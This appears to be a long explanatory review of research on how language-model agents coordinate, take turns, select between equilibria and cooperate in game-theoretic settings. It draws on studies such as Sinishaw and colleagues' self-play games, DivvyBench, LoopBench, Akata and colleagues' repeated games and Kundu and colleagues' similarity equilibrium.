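Sinishaw and colleagues tested whether language models can choose different actions as well as they can choose the same one. They ran about 53,000 one-round games with 13 models: two hosted commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and 11 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model played with copies of itself, knew this, and could not communicate. In the two-player games, it saw the payoff table and returned a probability for each of its two to ten actions. The researchers rotated the action labels so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like coordination.

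Their score compares the joint payoff, *a*, with three benchmarks: the best possible joint payoff *O*, the worst possible one *W*, and the joint payoff *N* in the worst equilibrium where all players use the same strategy.

s = (a − N)/(O − N) if a ≥ N, and s = (a − N)/(N − W) if a < N

A score of 0 therefore matches that equilibrium, 1 is the best possible result and −1 is the worst. In the left/right version of anti-coordination, where each agent earns 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they don't, *N* is 1, *O* is 2 and *W* is 0. Copies that choose differently only 25% of the time have a joint payoff of 0.5 and score −0.5. If both state the same probabilities, each puts about 85% on the same option.

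Many of the models did well at matching. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the Stag Hunt and in a public goods game, where contributing helps both players but costs the contributor. But several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B, scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination. They could have reached 0 in the left/right game by choosing each option with 50% probability. Some models also did badly in Battle of the Sexes, where Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. Most open-weight models scored near 0 in Chicken, but that game tests role-taking less clearly because two copies that both yield can still have a high joint payoff. Larger open-weight models did not consistently beat smaller ones, and the number of actions made little difference.

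The hosted models did much better. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible joint payoff in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.86 to 1.00 in four types, including anti-coordination, and 0.47 to 0.60 in Battle of the Sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods. Two copies with identical prompts and independent randomness can't average above 0 in the left/right game, so something must have differed between the copies of each hosted model, although Sinishaw and colleagues write that the agents had no player index to break the tie. The most likely difference is that the researchers queried the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If so, GPT-5.6 Luna's success is evidence that it can use a player number to choose a role.

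In the team games, two teams of two or three copies played each other. With two actions per agent, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B had the highest coordination score, at only 0.13. No model scored above 0 in "best shot", where one agent's effort can benefit everyone and the others should avoid making the same effort. With three actions, nearly all scores fell below 0. "Threshold", where each team has to reach a target number of contributors, was the only game in which any model still did clearly better. The researchers suggest that the number of possible team choices made teammates harder to predict. They did not run the two hosted models in teams because of the cost, so the weak team results apply only to fairly small open-weight models.

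### Labels without a rule

Yuan and colleagues studied role labels more directly with a test called DivvyBench. Two agents have ten steps to collect eight objects, such as balls on a table. In competitive episodes, an agent collects an object only if the other doesn't reach for it in the same step. In cooperative episodes, both must reach for the same object in the same step. Mixed episodes contain four objects of each kind. The agents choose simultaneously and can't talk, but they see what happened in earlier steps. In the main tests, both agents ran on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, and the prompt called one the Leader and the other the Follower.

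These labels did not help by themselves. At temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness, no pair completed a competitive episode with or without the labels. The label "leader" doesn't indicate which balls belong to the leader, so both agents reached for the same one, revised their choice in the same way and collided again.

Yuan and colleagues then compared several ways of instructing the agents, at a temperature of 0.7. In their own method, Theory of Scene, each agent works out whether a target needs one agent or both, orders the targets, and takes the share its role implies. The table shows how often pairs collected everything in time.

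| Instructions | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Predict the partner's move | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Avoid arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

In competitive episodes, predicting the partner helped even though only about 30% of the predictions were right, because a wrong guess can still send the two agents to different balls. The instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions comes from Hayler and colleagues' principles for agents that have never met. Any way of dividing the balls between two identical agents is arbitrary, so agents that strictly follow those principles can't commit to one.

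Theory of Scene also needs the labels, because its instructions tell the agents how to use a difference between them but don't create one. When the two agents had identical descriptions, they completed 0.7% of competitive episodes at temperature 0. Calling them "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and calling them "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. Without labels, raising the temperature to 1.0 increased completion to only 11.3%.

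Choosing at random would have worked nearly as well as Theory of Scene in competitive episodes. If each agent picked one of the remaining balls with equal probability, their choices would differ with probability 7/8 when eight balls were left, then 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2 as the balls ran out. They would finish in the minimum four steps only 27% of the time, but within the ten allowed steps about 98% of the time. Plain reasoning's 40.7% completion rate is therefore due more to poor randomisation than to the difficulty of the task. The rate also depends on the model, since pairs running GPT-OSS-20B with the same instructions completed 92.7% of episodes. Theory of Scene's main advantage over random choice is that it also works when the agents must converge, where random choice would almost always fail.

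Accidental differences between agents, like dice, can make it harder for them to choose the same thing. When the two agents saw the balls listed in opposite orders, the completion rate with plain reasoning rose from 40.7% to 94.7% in competitive episodes but fell from 96.7% to 0% in cooperative ones. Each agent still chose a prominent ball from its list, but different balls were now prominent in the two lists. Theory of Scene still completed 93.3% of the cooperative episodes, often because both agents sorted the names alphabetically.

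### Escaping a loop

Agents that can see past failures may find a tie-breaking rule themselves. In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) arranged 3, 5 or 11 agents in a ring and told each to pick one of two colours, avoiding its neighbours' colours. With an odd number of agents, at least one neighbouring pair must have the same colour. If three agents all start red, each sees two red neighbours and switches to blue, and then they all switch back. The loop ends if one of them waits while the others switch, which leaves only one matching pair.

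The agents saw their own and their neighbours' past colours and kept private notes between steps. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, began with the greedy rule, detected the oscillation, and wrote itself a note to wait a turn before switching. The researchers measured how close the agents came to the minimum number of clashes over 15 steps. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the start, and 100% meant the minimum throughout. o3 scored 58 to 73%, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano scored 1 to 4%. A simple program that updated its colour with a probability of 30% scored 75 to 83%, ahead of o3 on every ring. In the all-red triangle, such a rule has a 63% chance of breaking the loop at each step. But o3 was better at leaving a good arrangement alone. Clashes increased in at most 1.3% of its steps, compared with 7 to 11% for the program.

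Weaker models could sometimes use a strategy they hadn't found themselves. The smaller o3-mini failed on the triangle by itself but broke the loop in two of three trials after the researchers gave it o3's notes. In a separate small test, GPT-5.1 proposed that the agent with the smallest ID number should switch and the others should stay. Parsaee and colleagues had given every agent in LoopBench an ID number from the start, so GPT-5.1 only had to find a rule for using it.

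### Payoff differences as a tie-breaker

Differences in payoffs can provide both the label and the rule. In an asymmetric version of the taxi game, Auto has a permit only for the work entrance and Mobile only for the home entrance. Both earn 2 if each drives where its permit is valid, 0 if each drives to the other place, and 1 if they go to the same place. Whatever the other taxi does, Auto raises both payoffs by 1 if it drives to work instead of home, and Mobile does the same if it drives home instead of to work, so neither has to toss a coin or guess what the other will do.

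Knowing about a difference between the agents can help even when it doesn't make one action better whatever the other agent does. In the earlier game with a hard job and an easy one, each agent earns 5 if A does the hard job and 1 if they swap. Suppose they earn 0 if they pick the same job. Both ways of dividing the jobs are equilibria, because an agent that expects its partner to do one job should do the other, but one division is better for both agents. Two copies of the same model will each earn 5 if they both identify the better division and do their part, compared with an average of 1.5 if they toss coins. In principle, payoffs of 5.01 and 5 would differ enough for this to work, as long as both agents treat the higher payoff as decisive. Claude Opus 4.5 did not treat the higher payoff as decisive when it chose the lever with the red arrow.

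Each agent must also know the payoffs and which position it occupies. If only A knows that it is better at the hard job, B has no reason to leave that job to A. If both believe they are better at it, both will take it. Copies of one model are especially likely to make this mistake if they judge their own abilities, because they tend to reach the same verdict. It is more reliable to divide the work by a difference that both can observe, such as which agent has a permit or tool, or where each one is located.

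## Agreeing when each agent prefers a different outcome

Payoff differences help agents coordinate when both agents prefer the same outcome. In Battle of the Sexes, both agents want to match, but each prefers a different outcome. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which a couple chooses between a football game and the ballet.

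| | B: football | B: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| A: football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| A: ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

### The cost of choosing independently

As in the coding game, each agent will randomise only if its two options earn the same on average, so here each chooses its own favourite with probability 10/17, or about 59%. The agents both choose football with probability 10/17 × 7/17 and both choose ballet with the same probability, so they match in 140/289, or 48%, of rounds. Each earns about 4.1 on average. In 35% of rounds each chooses its own favourite, and in 17% each chooses the other's.

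Changing the probabilities would barely help identical agents. Like the two file reviewers, they can succeed at most half the time if they choose independently, so neither can average more than 4.25. An agent that always gives way earns 7 if its partner always insists, but both earn nothing if its partner always gives way too.

### Shared signals

A shared coin toss avoids these failures. If both agents choose football on heads and ballet on tails, they always match and each earns 8.5 on average. Neither gains by ignoring the coin. On tails, A would prefer football, but B will choose ballet, so A gets 7 by following the coin and 0 by ignoring it.

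This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, an idea that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In the general case, a device draws a combination of actions from known probabilities and tells each agent only its own part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by departing from its recommendation while the others follow theirs. For an agent that receives recommendation x, this means that

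Σ P(y | x) u(x, y) ≥ Σ P(y | x) u(x′, y)

for every alternative action x′. Here u is the agent's payoff, P(y | x) is the probability that the other agent has received recommendation y, and the sums run over all possible y. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which an agent's own recommendation tells it nothing about the other's.

A coin toss can still help the agents coordinate if they sometimes see different results. Suppose each agent gets its own report of the toss, and the reports agree with probability r. An agent whose report points to its less preferred option earns 7r on average by following it and 10(1 − r) by choosing its favourite, so it should follow the report as long as r is at least 10/17. If the reports agree 80% of the time, following them gives each agent 6.8 on average, still far more than choosing independently.

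The coin doesn't have to be fair either. If it lands on heads with probability w, A earns 7 + 3w and B earns 10 − 3w on average, and following the coin is an equilibrium for every w. The agents could therefore argue about w just as they argued about the evening. But an even split stands out more than, say, w = 0.63, so a fair coin is easier to agree on than either outcome.

Identical agents may also share a habit that can replace the coin, such as picking the first option, as in Sinishaw and colleagues' example. Unlike a fair coin, this habit favours the same agent every time as long as the order of the options stays the same.

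### Taking turns

When the game repeats, the agents can use the round number instead of a coin. If they choose football in odd rounds and ballet in even ones, each earns 85 over ten rounds. Always choosing football would give A 100 and B 70. The joint payoff is 170 either way, so taking turns is fairer and equally efficient. With an odd number of rounds, one agent ends up 3 points ahead, leaving a much smaller conflict than the original one.

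Agents that take turns between their preferred outcomes still need to agree on whose comes first. Akata and colleagues wrote a program that alternates between the two outcomes, starting with its partner's favourite. When two copies played each other, each started with the other's favourite and both switched after every round, so they never matched. One solution is for both agents to choose at random until they first match, then alternate from there.

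### Rules for choosing between unequal equilibria

In the football and ballet game, the two equilibria are mirror images, but often they aren't. Suppose matching on the first option gives A a payoff of 16 and B a payoff of 1, matching on the second gives A 5 and B 4, and a mismatch gives both 0. Game theorists have proposed several rules for selecting one equilibrium in such cases, and different rules can select different equilibria.

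| Outcome | Sum of payoffs | Product of payoffs | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 1) | 17 | 16 | 5 |
| (5, 4) | 9 | 20 | 4.24 |

The product rule selects (5, 4). In this game it is the same as risk dominance, because an agent that leaves a matching outcome loses its entire payoff. The rule reflects how confident the agents must be in each other. A should choose the first option if it thinks B is at least 24% likely to do so, but B should choose it only if it is at least 80% sure that A will. These thresholds add up to more than 100% exactly when the second outcome has the larger product. The rule assumes that the danger of misjudging the partner is what matters. Changing the units of one agent's payoffs doesn't affect the result, because it multiplies both products by the same factor.

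The square-root rule selects (16, 1). Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, derive it from a process in which agents start out undecided and gradually pay more attention to their payoffs. Each agent maximises

λ × (expected payoff) + (sum of the logarithms of its action probabilities).

When λ is 0, only the logarithms count, and the agent maximizes their sum by giving every option the same probability. As λ grows, payoffs matter more. Dong and Zhang follow the path of equilibria that starts at equal probabilities and select the outcome that path approaches.

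For two agents, they assign each matching outcome with payoffs a and b an index, which is the highest value that t/((1 + at)(1 + bt)) reaches for positive t. The path leads to the outcome with the lowest index. One divided by the index is the smallest value of 1/t + a + b + abt, which works out at

a + b + 2√(ab) = (√a + √b)².

The outcome with the largest sum of square roots therefore has the lowest index. The formula also shows that the rule is a compromise between maximizing the sum of the payoffs and maximizing their product. It gives (16, 1) a value of 17 + 8 = 25 and (5, 4) a value of 9 + 8.9 = 17.9, so the rule selects (16, 1), which has the larger sum but the smaller product.

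This result depends on more assumptions than the product rule does. The agents must start with no leaning towards any option, every mismatch must pay zero, and the mathematics works for the logarithmic term but not for other common models of imperfect choice. The payoffs must also be in comparable units. If B's payoffs are four times as large, the outcomes become (16, 4) and (5, 16), and the rule switches to the second. The rule can also fail with three agents. Dong and Zhang compare an outcome that pays 16, 1 and 1 with one that pays 4.41 to each agent. The second has the larger sum of square roots, but their process leads to the first.

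Neither rule settles the football and ballet game, where the two outcomes tie on both measures. Real agents are also not bound by either rule. An agent should follow a selection rule only if it expects its partner to follow the same one, and the partners may disagree about the rule for the same reason they disagree about the outcome. In the example above, A's owner would favour square roots and B's owner would favour products. If each agent followed its owner's rule, their choices would not match and they would earn nothing.

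### Focal points when payoffs differ

An obvious label might resolve this disagreement. Even if A slightly prefers one meeting place and B another, both could go to the famous one. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested this with people. In one version, the Chicago Skyscrapers game, they told participants to imagine that they and a randomly paired University of Chicago student each had to choose where to go. Some participants saw equal payoffs and others saw unequal ones.

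People often coordinated on the option with the prominent label when the payoffs were equal, but with even a tiny difference in payoffs, the labels lost much of their effect and people frequently failed to match. The pattern of failures changed in complicated ways with the size of the difference. Crawford and colleagues suggest that this pattern fits "level-k" models, in which people start from a guess about how an unreflective player would act and reason only a few steps from there, rather than all the way to an equilibrium.

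To see how a tiny difference could matter so much, suppose two players have different favourite places, and each earns 10.1 for matching at its own favourite and 10 for matching at the other's. An unreflective player goes to its own favourite. A player that thinks one step ahead expects this, so it goes to its partner's favourite. Two players of the same type therefore miss each other, while an unreflective player and one that thinks one step ahead match. With equal payoffs, neither player has a favourite to reason about, so both can use the label to choose the same place.

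In a 2015 follow-up, Parravano and Poulsen found that higher stakes led people to coordinate on the prominent label more often when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when payoffs were unequal. With unequal payoffs, coordination stayed close to the rates that both independent randomising and the level-k model predict.

These experiments were with people, so they don't show whether language models' focal points are equally fragile. Aharon and colleagues' questions about labels, for example, gave both partners the same score for a match. Agents with different owners will often have at least slightly different preferences, so tests with equal payoffs may overstate how well labels would work for them.

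### GPT-4 and the alternating partner

Akata and colleagues studied how language models handle the conflict when a game is repeated. They tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. The paper appeared in 2025, but the models date from 2022 and 2023. In each round, the prompt included the payoffs and the results so far, with the options labeled J and F. The model answered with a single letter, at temperature 0.

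GPT-4 achieved 99% of the score possible under ideal conditions in games with an obvious best choice for both players, but 80% in "biased" games, the family that includes Battle of the Sexes. The researchers then paired it with their alternating program, because people often settle into taking turns in this game. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds and matched the program's choice in only five. This earned it 50 points, while following the pattern would have earned it 85, so its behaviour was a mistake even for an agent that cared only about its own payoff.

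GPT-4 still didn't alternate when the researchers changed the order and names of the options, the units of the payoffs or the story around the game. But it could recognise the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it saw the same history as an outside observer.

The researchers then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. As player 1, GPT-4 now began alternating in round 5 and matched the program in 80% of rounds, up from 50%, but its matching rate as player 2 fell from 50% to 30%.

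Predicting first also helped GPT-4 match a copy of itself. Two copies matched in 60% of rounds without the prediction prompt and in every round with it. But with the prompt they always matched on player 1's favourite, so player 1 earned 100 and player 2 earned 70. Experimenters should report who got which outcome as well as how often the agents matched, because agents can match in every round while always favouring the same player.

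In another experiment, 195 people each played ten rounds against one of the two versions of GPT-4. Those who faced the version that predicted first matched more often and scored about 0.7 points more per round. They were also more likely to think they were playing with a person.

### Tests with newer models

Affonso's tests of 25 models included the same payoffs and a version that swapped which option favoured which player. The swap helps distinguish coordination from a preference for one label. But the pooled coordination rates don't show whether newer models have overcome GPT-4's difficulty.

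*VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that can process images, including several leading ones from 2025, on games including Battle of the Colors, a visual variant of Battle of the Sexes. Scores were scaled so that random play gets 0 and the best reference agent gets 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 33.8, followed by o3 with 16.7 and UI-TARS-1.5 with 13.6. The other 12 models all scored 4 or less.

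Here too, a model could predict another agent's moves without playing well itself. In a separate test, o3 correctly predicted another agent's next move in Battle of the Colors 61.5% of the time, compared with 26.5% for random guessing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 43.2% of the time but scored only 2.5 when it played. The comparison with GPT-4 is loose because these models also had to read the images correctly, and even o3 identified only about 85% of the basic elements in this game.

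The most direct evidence on 2026 models comes from Sinishaw and colleagues' single-round games. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.47 to 0.60, which in a two-option Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 3 and 2 would mean matching in 72 to 79% of games. That is much better than randomising, but copies of one model could match every time if they shared a rule for this game.

Messages might help, since one agent could propose taking turns. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, using the football and ballet payoffs. The agents played one or ten rounds in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. The researchers gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality, which they didn't reveal to its partner. In half the experiments, each agent also sent its partner one message before every choice.

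Overall, the messages made coordination worse. Over ten rounds without messages, GPT-4o went from almost never matching to matching moderately often, but with messages it improved only slightly. Llama 4 Maverick improved a little over the rounds without messages and got slightly worse with them. The effect varied by language. Llama 4 Maverick did as well or better with messages in Vietnamese, but often slightly worse in English and Arabic. Pairs with selfish personalities earned less across the conditions.

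These differences are uncertain because each configuration ran only ten times and the confidence intervals are wide. The reason for the decline is also unclear, because the researchers measured the length and vocabulary of the messages but not whether the agents proposed turns, made promises or kept them. Both agents may have announced the same intention. If both offer to give way, or both insist, they still haven't agreed on an outcome. Whether an agent should believe such a message is a separate problem.

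### The advantage of inflexibility

An agent that never adapts can do very well against one that does. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, showed this in simulations of Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 3 and 2. Their agents were simple programs, not language models. Some kept a running estimate of each action's payoff and usually chose the action with the higher estimate. Others, meant to represent expert human players, knew the payoffs and never learned. They worked out the partner's best reply to each of their own actions, then chose the action that would give them the highest payoff if the partner replied that way. In this game, they always chose the action that matched their preferred outcome.

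When the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, the inflexible agent got its preferred equilibrium against every type of learner. The learners gave way because doing so earned them 2, while insisting on their own favourite earned 0. But two inflexible agents insisted on different outcomes in every round and earned nothing. In Chicken, two such agents did even worse, losing 10 each in every round because neither gave way.

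Learners that remembered the last two rounds sometimes reached a more even result when paired with each other. In several pairings, each agent chose each option about half the time. These frequencies don't show whether the agents were taking turns or randomizing independently. In one pairing, the even split disappeared when the two learners swapped positions.

The results for GPT-4 fit this pattern. When a copy that predicted before choosing played as player 1 against an ordinary copy, it chose its favourite in only one round out of ten, and the pair matched in nine. The ordinary copy got its favourite in almost every round without adapting. The same inflexibility lost GPT-4 35 points against the alternating program, which followed a fixed schedule and never gave way. Inflexibility helps an agent only if its partner notices and responds. The partner can learn about it from earlier rounds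 or the agent's reputation, but may have no way of knowing in a single round between strangers.

Whether an owner should want an inflexible agent also depends on how many others there are. Suppose flexible agents take turns with each other, for 8.5 each, and give way to inflexible ones, for 7. An inflexible agent earns 10 against a flexible partner and 0 against another inflexible one. If a share f of all partners is inflexible, the average payoffs are:

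- inflexible: 10(1 − f)
- flexible: 8.5(1 − f) + 7f

Inflexible agents earn more than flexible ones only when f is below about 18%. But if flexible agents can't take turns and earn only 4.1 with each other, inflexible agents earn more until f reaches about 46%. Teaching flexible agents to take turns therefore raises their payoffs and gives owners less reason to build inflexible ones.

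## Cooperating against self-interest with equal payoffs

In Battle of the Sexes, the agents prefer different matching outcomes but each still gains by matching, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma each gains by defecting. Suppose two coding agents work on related software, and each can spend computing time worth 1 point writing up the bugs it has found, which saves the other agent time worth 3 points.

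| | B: cooperate | B: defect |
|---|---|---|
| A: cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A: defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A earns 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A earns −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. A earns 1 more by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for B, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. If both cooperated, each would earn 2 instead of 0.

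### Repeating the game

Now suppose the agents play again and again, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. The discount factor δ is the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. An agent that always cooperates with such a partner earns

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects earns 3 now and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3. For any cost and benefit, the same calculation gives a threshold of cost divided by benefit. If the cost and benefit differed between the agents, each would have its own threshold.

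This threshold is low. If δ is the probability of another round, a value of 1/3 means that the game lasts only 1.5 rounds on average. But the agents must not know which round is the last. In a game of exactly ten rounds, neither agent can punish a defection in round 10, so both defect. Their choices in round 9 then can't affect round 10, so they defect in round 9 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

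The agents must also see what their partners do. Suppose a partner notices each defection with probability q. Defecting gains 1 now and, with probability q, loses 2 in every later round, so the threshold for δ becomes 1/(1 + 2q). If partners notice half of all defections, δ must be at least 1/2. Finally, the agents must keep the same partner, because an agent can otherwise escape punishment by defecting and moving on to a partner who doesn't know its past.

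Even when all these conditions hold, permanent defection is an equilibrium, because cooperating with a partner that always defects lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and brings no later benefit. The choice between cooperating until someone defects and always defecting resembles a Stag Hunt. With δ = 1/2, an agent should choose the first strategy only if it is at least 50% sure that its partner will too. With δ = 0.9, about 6% is enough.

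### Partners that choose alike

Cooperating can have a higher expected payoff than defecting, even in a single round, if the partner is likely to make the same choice. Suppose A thinks there is a probability p that B will choose as A does. A's expected payoff is then 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 from cooperating and 3(1 − p) from defecting, so cooperating is better if p is above 2/3.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, built an equilibrium concept on this kind of reasoning. In a symmetric game, let both players use the same strategy s. A player that considers switching to another strategy s′ assumes that its partner will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stay with s. The pair is in a similarity equilibrium if, for every s′,

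u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s),

where u is the player's payoff from its own strategy, written first, and its partner's. If b is 0, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the partner is an exact copy, and the players must use whichever shared strategy pays best.

In the bug-report game, an agent that leaves mutual cooperation earns 3 if its partner still cooperates and 0 if its partner switches too, which happens with probability b. Its average is 3(1 − b), which is no better than the 2 it earns from mutual cooperation if b is at least 1/3. An agent that leaves mutual defection averages 2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1, which is better than the 0 it earns from mutual defection if b is above 1/3. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only similarity equilibrium when b is above 1/3. In the repeated game, mutual defection is still an equilibrium too.

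The thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3 are consistent. If a partner follows the agent's switch one time in three and otherwise picks either action with equal probability, it makes the same choice as the agent two times in three. Both calculations measure how much more likely the partner is to cooperate when the agent does. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and the partner's cooperation raises it by 3, so this difference has to be more than a third for the agent to benefit from cooperating.

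This reasoning fails under causal decision theory, because A's choice doesn't cause B's, and A earns 1 more by defecting whatever B does. Under evidential decision theory, A should judge each action by the outcome it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. If B is very similar to A, A's cooperation is good evidence that B cooperates. Kundu and colleagues add that game theorists usually treat separate players' decisions as independent, which makes less sense for AI agents that may run on the same model. But they don't claim to settle which theory is right, and offer their equilibrium mainly as a description of how language models behave.

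The reply is most convincing for deterministic copies with the same prompt. Like the two file reviewers, they always choose the same action, so the only possible results are 2 each and 0 each. It is less convincing for two agents that gave the same answers in 80% of past tests, because those tests may reveal little about this decision. Likeness also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two copies that reason causally will both defect.

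### How models respond to similarity scores

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, so the threshold is 1/2. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a similarity score, from 0 to 100%, for how alike it and its partner reason about the same strategic problem. Each model made ten decisions at each score.

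When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With the scores, the models split:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. In one of its responses at 100%, it argued that defection was better in every case and that its partner would conclude the same.
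- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often, 70% of the time, at a score of 80%, but went back to always defecting at higher scores.
- GPT-4o mixed the two actions at every score and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

The models that responded to the score mostly did so for their own benefit. Their reasoning often mentioned their own payoff and the likelihood that both players would make the same choice, but seldom the total payoff. They also responded to the size of the partner's gain. When the researchers raised it from 2 to 5 or 10, which lowers the threshold to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached 10 to 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference.

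Other changes affected cooperation even though they should not have. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Adding a third player also reduced cooperation, although the theoretical threshold was still 50%. In that game, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and only Gemini cooperated at high rates once the score reached 60%.

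The models were also poor at distinguishing informative scores from uninformative ones. The researchers told them that the score came from one of ten sources, including tests of moral judgment, personality and academic knowledge, but the source made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated more as the score rose even when it came from random coin tosses or die rolls, which contain no information about either player. DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. A model that cooperates because of a meaningless score will lose to a partner like GPT-5.4 mini, which defects whatever the score.

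When the researchers calculated real similarity scores, the models' payoffs depended on who measured the similarity. The payoff was 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. The models averaged 1.02 when the scores were based on how often two models gave the same answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. They averaged 1.62 when each model judged the similarity itself from the other's answers and explanations on the same test. The models rated each other as much more alike than their answers were.

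### Ten-round games across providers

Affonso's comparison of 25 models includes ten games about cooperation, among them four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation varied far more than coordination did, from 1.5% of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the models show how different the underlying behaviour was:

| Model | All rounds | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
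|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | under 3% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both rewarded cooperation and punished defection, but only Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the last round. The prompts stated the number of rounds, so these games don't test cooperation in endless games. The backward argument implies that a rational agent facing another rational agent would defect throughout, but it fails if the partner might follow a simple rule such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat in the bug-report game, always cooperating earns 20 over ten rounds and always defecting earns 3. Cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 21, the highest possible score. If both agents do this, they earn 18 each,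 less than the 20 each they would earn by cooperating to the end.

Some of the spread comes from the design. The nine most advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. How often an agent that copies its partner cooperates depends on the partner, so the overall rates of the two groups aren't directly comparable. The paper also reports inconsistent trial counts, with 54,560 for the larger group alone but 51,906 in total.

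Affonso concludes that a model's provider predicts its cooperation better than its size or generation does. The four most advanced Anthropic models fit this conclusion, with cooperation rates between 69% and 71.5%. But the rates for Google's models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, while those for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 had a rate of 48.4%. An owner who upgrades an agent therefore can't assume that the new version will cooperate as the old one did.

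### Free-riding by reasoning models

Public goods games extend the dilemma to groups. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven share one pool, a contributed token returns 0.23 to its contributor and gives the other six 1.37 between them. Before contributing, the agents chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and one without this option. The agents' identifiers changed every round, so no agent could single out another for what it had done in earlier rounds.

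The researchers counted an agent as a free rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
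| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The five lowest rows are all reasoning models, which contributed less than the conventional models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can undermine cooperation. But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and they differed from the others in more than reasoning. Comparing effort levels within o3-mini is a closer test, and there more reasoning effort raised the average contribution, although the share of free riders was also highest at high effort. These models are now old. The prompts also didn't state a goal, so whether a model kept or contributed its tokens may have depended on whether it assumed it was supposed to maximise its own total.

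### Contributing when it cannot help

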